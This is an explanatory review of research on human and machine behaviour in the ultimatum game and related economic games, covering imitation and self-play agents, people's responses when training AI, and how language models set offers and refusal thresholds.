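Half an hour of human driving was enough because the program learned to drive mostly through self-play, with the equivalent of about 63 years of simulated experience. The human data mainly had to guide it towards familiar ways of driving. Because the recorded road users could not react to the program, the test is a better measure of how well it fits in with traffic than of how well it negotiates with other road users.

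An ultimatum responder would probably need more human data than the driving program did. Human drivers try to avoid crashes and the program is rewarded for avoiding them, so the reward and the human anchor mostly favour the same behaviour. When an ultimatum offer is low, the responder earns more coins by accepting, but the human anchor favours rejecting. Where the human data has gaps, self-play can only teach the responder to accept.

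### Imitating a responder and bargaining with one

A program that answers offers as people do has to reproduce their refusals, whereas one that makes good offers to people needs a realistic model of refusals but can itself be a pure reward maximiser. The second program makes the offer that earns it the most on average, given how often people accept each amount, which is called a best response. It needs no sense of fairness, and its play does not look human, because it makes the same offer every time while human proposers vary.

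The two goals can differ greatly, as in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints, and a team scores up to 25. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained human-like partners on more than 100,000 two-player games, using imitation followed by anchored self-play. They then tested other agents with these partners and measured how well each agent predicted human moves. Methods that used human data had only 1,858 games.

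| Method | Average score with human-like partners | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 2.1 | 0.86 |
| Anchored self-play | 12.8 | 0.96 |
| Self-play alone | 10.2 | 12.60 |
| Best response to imitation | 19.4 | 10.82 |
| Off-belief learning (no human data) | 21.0 | 1.33 |

The imitator predicted people most accurately but was by far the worst partner, whereas the best response was a good partner but predicted people very poorly. A single measure of "human-likeness" would not have shown this difference. With data from the full set of games, the best response scored 22.6, so part of its shortfall was due to too little data.

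In Hanabi, off-belief learning, a method designed for playing with unfamiliar partners, beat every method that used the small set of human games. This is an objection to the idea that an agent needs human records to play well with people. It applies less to the ultimatum game, because a program cannot work out from the rules and payoffs alone that people refuse an offer of two coins half the time. Moreover, the Hanabi partners were programs, and Dizdarević and colleagues say final validation requires games with people.

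A best response to a model of people also tends to favour offers whose acceptance rate the model overestimates. This is a particular risk for low offers, which are rare in the records because proposers seldom make them. Suppose people accept two coins half the time, but the records contain only five such offers, four of which were accepted. The program calculates that offering two will earn 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 coins on average, more than the five from an even split, when it will really earn four. With only five records, the chance of seeing at least four acceptances is about 19%. With 100 records, the chance of an error large enough to make offering two look better than an even split is below 1%.

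An anchor on human proposers can limit the damage. If people offered five coins eight times as often as two, the choice rule weights an offer of two against an offer of five by

$$\tfrac18\,e^{(6.4-5)/\lambda}$$

With λ = 1 this is about 0.5, so the program still makes the even split twice as often as the mistaken offer. With λ below about 0.67 it makes the mistaken offer more often. The anchor helps because, if proposers avoid low offers after seeing them fail, the rarity of those offers is evidence that they fail. Bakhtin and colleagues give a similar reason for Diplodocus's advantage over BRBot, which they think overfitted its imperfect model of human players.

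### When the game changes

A program that imitates people learns which choices they made under particular conditions, but the reasons for those choices may matter when the conditions change. In the experiment by Buskens and colleagues, refusals of low offers fell from 33.3% in the ordinary game to 6.5% in the impunity game, where refusing does not reduce the proposer's payoff. A program that had learned only from the ordinary game would still refuse a third of low offers in the impunity game.

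Adjusting λ does not solve the problem. For an offer of two coins, a λ of about one coin would lower the refusal rate from 33.3% to 6.5%. But the responder's own coins are the same in both games, so the program would also refuse only 6.5% of these offers in the ordinary game. It needs either a payoff that differs between the games or human records from both games.

A designer can prepare for such changes by collecting choices from many different games. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and Enke, 2024) analyses over 90,000 choices from more than 2,400 two-player matrix games, in which both players choose at the same time and a table lists their payoffs. A neural network predicted these choices better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour, so human play evidently has regularities that those theories miss.

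Zhu and colleagues then modified the network to make it interpretable. In the resulting model, people's ability to choose the best response and to reason about what the other player will do depends on the game's complexity. This is evidence against using one fixed level of error, such as a softmax temperature, for every game.

These results come from people's first attempts at games with simultaneous moves, so they do not directly predict how someone responds to an offer they have already seen. A comparable dataset for bargaining would vary the stakes, the proposer's alternatives, and how a refusal affects each player. Researchers could also use it to test theories such as inequity aversion more rigorously, by training a network on the same choices and measuring how much predictable behaviour the theory fails to capture.

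### People who know they are training a program

Records can also mislead because people change their behaviour when they know what the records are for. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five ultimatum experiments in which some responders were told that their answers would train an AI proposer. These responders changed their answers to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they stood to benefit.

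The earlier paper *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two such experiments. Each participant responded to 24 offers of a share of $10, and received a small percentage of their winnings from one randomly chosen round. In the first experiment, 110 people expected to meet the AI they were training in a later session, and 103 were told nothing about training. The first group refused significantly more offers of $1 to $3.

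Selfishness could explain that result, because refusing an offer now might bring a better one from the same AI later. The second experiment therefore added a group whose AI would face only other people. This group refused unfair offers about as often as those training an AI for themselves, and both groups refused more often than the control group.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reversed the AI's role by having participants train an AI responder, which would later answer proposals from them or from others. Teaching it to accept low offers would have earned participants more, both immediately and later, but they still rejected unfair ones. A calculated attempt to raise future earnings is therefore less likely to be the general explanation. The motive remains uncertain. The researchers did not ask participants in the 2024 experiments about their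 motives or strategies, according to Washington University in St. Louis' article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Kool suggests there that people may not have been thinking about future consequences and may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject offers that seemed unfair.

A fairly small distortion in how people respond during training can change what a program learns to offer. Suppose people normally accept four coins out of ten 90% of the time. A proposer then earns 5.4 coins on average by offering four, more than the five from an even split. If the people training the program accept four coins only 80% of the time, the recorded average falls to 4.8 and the program learns to offer five. Its offers are fairer, but it earns five coins instead of six from anyone who would have accepted four.

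The change in behaviour can outlast the training. In the 2024 experiments, Treiman and colleagues invited participants back and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one earlier still refused more often. Their records may therefore match their own later behaviour quite well but overstate how often other people refuse.

A designer who wants to model ordinary bargaining between strangers should use records from people who had no reason to think they were teaching a program. If the program will keep learning from the people it bargains with, and they know it, the stricter records from people who thought they were teaching a program may be better.

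## Language models as bargainers

A language model is a program that continues text, and it earns no money by bargaining well. Some language models nevertheless refuse low offers when a prompt describes the ultimatum game, probably because of their training. Developers first train the model to predict human writing, which includes complaints about greed, stories of people rejecting insulting deals, and many accounts of the ultimatum game. They then tune the model on human judgements to make it more likely to produce answers people rate highly.

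When a language model refuses an offer, it may be reproducing a norm that people describe, such as sharing equally, or the published result of a famous experiment. The refusal may also reflect a stable preference, meaning that the model weighs money against fairness in the same way regardless of what the game is called or how much a refusal pays. These explanations predict the same answers in the ordinary game, so researchers have to change the rules to tell them apart.

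Tuning could push a model in either direction. Li and Shirado (2025) suggest in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that human feedback rewards cooperative answers. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose that a model tuned to be agreeable may concede too early, which would make a responder accept low offers. Their experiments used longer bargaining games and auctions, not the ultimatum game.

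### Offers and thresholds

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, put four models in both roles of a $100 game and collected 100 valid answers for each role. As responder, GPT-4o set its minimum acceptable offer at $1 every time. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would also accept significantly lower offers than people would, while DeepSeek-V3 did not differ significantly from them. Only Qwen made significantly higher offers than human proposers. Looking only at offers would therefore have made three of the four models seem human-like, including GPT-4o and Llama, which were more willing than people to accept low offers.

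Wang and colleagues also ran a kind of Turing test. They repeatedly drew one answer from a model and one from a person, and checked which was more common among people. A model passed if its answer was at least as common as the person's in more than half of the draws. GPT-4o passed in every game, despite giving the same threshold every time. The test cannot detect a lack of variety, because a program that always gave the most common human answer would win or tie every comparison. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's answers, averaged over five decisions, was 5% of the possible range, compared with 23% for people.

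Li and Shirado found a different threshold for GPT-4o. Their prompt explained the rules for splitting 100 points and asked for the lowest offer the model would accept. Over 100 runs, the answers averaged 10 points, with a standard deviation of about 12. The difference may come from the wording or from the version of the model. The prompt also described future interaction as uncertain, so the game was not clearly one-shot. Both thresholds are low by human standards, since most people refuse offers of 20% or less.

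Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Wang and colleagues gave their models 14 personas based on traits such as gender, education or occupation. Adding a persona significantly changed the responder's threshold in 29 of the 56 combinations of model and persona, compared with 7 of 56 for contributions to a public good. Replacing an open question with a list of 21 amounts significantly changed 11 of 20 results across all the games.

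### Changing what a refusal pays

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested whether models memorise a threshold for refusing offers or calculate one. Twelve small models that anyone can download responded to offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points out of 100. In one version a refusal paid nothing, as in the standard game. In the other it paid the responder 40 points, so a money-maximiser should refuse every offer below 40. A model that had only memorised the human result would refuse offers below about 30 and accept the rest.

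The two accounts differ only on offers between 30 and 40. In an earlier design, each model also made the offers, and seven of the nine never offered an amount in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore fixed the list of offers in advance. The table gives the approximate offer at which some of the models switched from refusing to accepting.

| Model | Refusal pays nothing | Refusal pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
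| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | No clear switch | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | Accepts everything | Accepts everything |

Qwen3-32B is the clearest case of a memorised threshold. It refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which gave it 7 and 3 points fewer than refusing would have. Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points when refusing would have given it 40. According to Bin Tareaf, only R1-Distill, a small model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, placed its threshold correctly. It refused offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more.

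A concern for fairness does not justify accepting 37 points, as some models did. If the proposer gets nothing after a refusal, the Fehr–Schmidt utility of accepting 37 is 37 − 26α, and the utility of refusing is 40 − 40β. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, accepting is worth 11 and refusing 16. Refusing is also better for the other three types of responder in Fehr and Schmidt's calibration. However, a purely selfish program would also refuse, so refusing shows that a model responds to payoffs but not that it cares about fairness.

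The experiment also shows that an overall refusal rate reveals little about how a model plays. On this list, a model that refused 44% of offers at random would have the same rate as one that refused only the four offers below 33. Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B refused nearly everything in the ordinary game, including offers close to half. Models' answers when asked whether they recognised the game did not predict how they played either.

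### Do reasoning models play for money?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Li and Shirado compared such models with ordinary ones from the same developers, running each 100 times per game. The table gives average gifts in the dictator game and minimum acceptable offers in the ultimatum game, out of 100 points.

| Ordinary and reasoning model | Gift, ordinary | Gift, reasoning | Minimum offer, ordinary | Minimum offer, reasoning |
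|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6 | 42.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 47.3 | 29.7 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 48.8 | 27.6 | 10.0 | 21.9 |

Reasoning made dictators less generous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average gift also fell, from 41.0 to 32.1, when it used extended thinking. None of these averages was close to zero, the gift that maximises the dictator's money, and three of the four ended near the human average of 25% to 30%.

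Reasoning does not reliably make responders more willing to accept low offers in the ultimatum game, so they do not follow the same pattern. Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning models enforce norms less, but the drop in o1's minimum acceptable offer could be due to chance (P = 0.083), and the minimum rose for both DeepSeek and Claude.

DeepSeek-R1's average threshold of 21.9 almost exactly matches the average in Fehr and Schmidt's calibrated population, but comparing only the averages would miss a large difference in spread. R1's standard deviation is 3.4, compared with about 15 in that population. R1 would probably accept an offer of 30 in nearly every run, whereas 40% of the calibrated responders would refuse it.

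Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that reasoning made models' choices more consistent and pushed them towards the highest expected payoff in lotteries. Lotteries involve no second person, so this result does not show how the models would respond to an unfair offer. Consistent choices can also be generous. In a separate task where players repeatedly divided points between themselves and another person, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices were almost perfectly consistent with maximising some utility, yet as a dictator it always gave away half.

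These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, which developers use to train many reasoning models, because the paired models may differ in other ways. R1-Distill learned from another model's output, so its result does not isolate that effect either. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model, using the money they won from strangers as the reward, and compare their refusals before and after training. Results for simpler learners suggest that the copies would come to accept almost any offer if they saw it before answering. All the models named here are at least a generation old, so newer ones need testing.

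### Telling a model to be selfish

In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 tended to make fair offers unless told otherwise. It offered nothing when told to be selfish and everything when told to be altruistic. Offering nothing exaggerates selfishness, because a proposer who wanted to make money would offer human responders close to half.

They also had an assistant infer the other players' policy from their offers and write it down for later use. An assistant that had learned a selfish policy with dollars made selfish offers when dividing dollars, but when the players divided grams of medicine, its offers moved towards the altruistic starting policy the researchers had given it. An instruction that works in one version of the game may therefore fail when only the thing being divided changes.

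There is less evidence on responders. In Albayaydh and Zhao's summary of earlier work, models refuse low offers unless told to act as purely rational maximisers, though results vary between models and prompts. GPT-4o's threshold of $1 is an exception, since its prompt gave no such instruction. Tak and colleagues told models to maximise their payoff in some prompts but averaged the results over all wordings, so their results do not show the instruction's effect. They found that prompts or internal changes meant to induce sadness or disgust made most models refuse more offers, as these emotions do in people. They suspect that the models may have learned this from descriptions of the human experiments.

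### What inside a model drives giving

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for the source of its generosity. Their main experiments used the dictator game, not the ultimatum game. The model gave away 46.4% on average with a neutral prompt, 49.1% when the prompt called it a generous decision maker, and 22.1% when a one-word change to the prompt made it selfish.

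The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They selected 2,048 features whose values consistently differed between the generous and selfish prompts. They kept the generous prompt but replaced some of these features' values with those recorded under the selfish one. Replacing the values of features associated with multi-step reasoning tasks cut giving by 10.3 percentage points. The reduction was 1.0 point for features associated with quicker judgements and 0.6 points for a random set of the remaining features.

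Because the prompt stayed the same, this is good evidence that some of the selected features affect giving. Zhang and colleagues also combined the differences into a single adjustment to add to the model's activity under a neutral prompt. The adjustment worked in several other games, including the ultimatum game, but barely changed answers to arithmetic puzzles. This is evidence against the model having memorised a separate answer for each game, but it could still have learned a general concept of generosity from text.

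In the ultimatum game, the generous adjustment raised both the model's offers and the minimum it would accept as responder. Generosity alone does not explain the higher minimum, because a person who cares about others need not demand more from them. The adjustment may instead strengthen something closer to a preference for equal shares.

### Paying to punish unfairness towards others

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied third-party punishment, which is not an ultimatum game. One player divides 30 points with another while an observer watches. The observer has 10 points and can give up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The observer has not been treated unfairly and gains no money by punishing.

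The main study compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated participants based on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment cost more. The models punished more often overall. Their punishment jumped when the split changed from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high as the inequality grew. They responded less to cost than people did. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more, while the reasoning models were closer to people.

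Liu and colleagues report that o3-mini's odds of punishing were 11.7 times the human odds. At that ratio, if a person would punish in 20% of cases, the model would punish in about 75%.

Asking participants to rate their emotions increased punishment among both people and models, and the effect was larger for three of the four models than for people. This shows that an extra question can change the behaviour a researcher is trying to measure. The ratings are text that the models produced on request, so they do not establish that the models felt anything.

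A model that punishes on someone else's behalf may still accept low offers in the ultimatum game. In Li and Shirado's experiments, GPT-4o paid to punish a player who had taken points from a third person in 98 of 100 runs. It punished a partner who had failed to return its generosity in only 13, and it accepted ultimatum offers of about 10%. These games also differ in their costs and payoffs, but a designer should not use a model's behaviour in one to predict its behaviour in another.

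### Letting a model bargain for someone

People may also use a language model to bargain on their behalf. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked whether this changes what other people consider appropriate. In two experiments, 2,658 participants from the UK and the US rated possible choices and could earn a bonus for matching the most common rating. The results therefore measure what people think others approve of, rather than what they would do themselves.

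In the dictator game, people rated offers from a language model as less appropriate than the same offers from a person, although the most common rating did not change. In the ultimatum game, they considered it more appropriate to refuse a model's offer than a person's. They objected no more to a refusal by a model acting for someone than to a refusal by a person.

Sanfey and colleagues found that people refused low offers less often when they came from a computer than from a person. But that computer wasn't playing for anyone, whereas a model that makes an offer on someone's behalf wins money for that person. Niszczota and Antoniou cite two 2025 studies in which people actually played against AI proposers. In one, people set a higher minimum offer for AI proposers than for human ones, and in the other they refused more of the AI proposers' unfavourable offers. Someone who delegates an offer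 to a model may therefore need to offer more than they would in person.

### How to test a model

An evaluator should first ask the model to respond to a fixed list of offers, then change one feature of the game at a time. The right-hand column describes how a human-like model should respond or, where human data are lacking, what would be a sensible response to the new rules.

| Change | Expected result |
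|---|---|
| Rename the players, the currency and the game, or reorder the answers | The rejection curve stays about the same |
| Multiply the sum by ten | The share offered hardly changes, and refusals fall slightly |
| Pay the responder 40 out of 100 for refusing | The model refuses most offers below 40 |
| Keep an offer of two out of ten but change the proposer's alternative | Refusals are most common if the proposer could have offered five, and least common if the only alternative was zero |
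| Let the proposer keep their share after a refusal | Refusals become less common |
| Simulate many different people | Thresholds vary as widely as human ones |

Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order of the two actions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Most changes to presentation alone had no detectable effect. Of 71 such comparisons, 8 were significant, compared with 56 of 111 when the content of the prompt changed. Anyone evaluating a model therefore has to try several rewordings, because one may leave the results unchanged even if others would alter them.

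Researchers have published human results for games that vary the proposer's alternatives and for the game in which the proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses, so a model may have memorised those too. The strongest test uses unpublished rules and new human data. It should also use the same question format for people and models, since people refuse more offers when they state a minimum in advance.

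Collecting more answers also makes the measured refusal rate more precise. If a model refuses a given offer half the time, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 20 answers and about 10 with 100. But running one prompt 100 times resembles asking one person the same question 100 times, so it measures how much the model's answers vary rather than how much people differ.

Researchers usually simulate different people by giving a model personas, but Wang and colleagues cite evidence that a model assigned a social identity tends to answer the way outsiders describe that group rather than the way its members answer. Anyone judging such a simulation should therefore compare each simulated group with real members of that group, and check that answers vary as much within the simulated group as within the real one.

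### Models as substitutes for human subjects

Language models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so researchers can use them to find confusing instructions or choose between designs before paying human participants. Researchers can also run experiments on models that are impossible with people, such as changing a few of a model's internal features while keeping the question the same.

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports that simulated people, with profiles drawn from a large values survey, offered an average of 41.0 out of 100 in a single round. In a separate test, 300 pairs played ten rounds, and the average offer fell from 40.0 to 26.9. Refusals peaked at 19% in the seventh round and dropped to about 2% by the end.

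The paper overstates how consistent this pattern is with human experiments. People in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment still offered at least 36% on average after 40 rounds, and in the four-country experiment the most common offer was still at least 40% after ten rounds. Players in both experiments changed partners, so the comparison is not exact, but neither experiment produced anything like a population that offers 27% and refuses almost nothing.

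Bin Tareaf found the same weakness in a game where players contribute to a shared fund. First-round contributions were close to the human average for eight of the eleven models with enough data, but none matched the human average in the last round. Average ultimatum offers ranged from 20% to 60% across the twelve models, and only one model's offers were reliably within five percentage points of the human average. A result from one model is therefore weak evidence about language models in general and even weaker evidence about people.

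Language models are least useful as substitutes for human players in the standard ultimatum game, because researchers already have plenty of human data. To simulate a realistic responder, they can draw acceptance thresholds from that data instead of prompting a model. Using a model is more tempting in a new game with no human data, but then nobody can tell whether its answers match what people would do. A reasonable compromise is to use models to pick out the most informative of many possible experiments, then run those with people.
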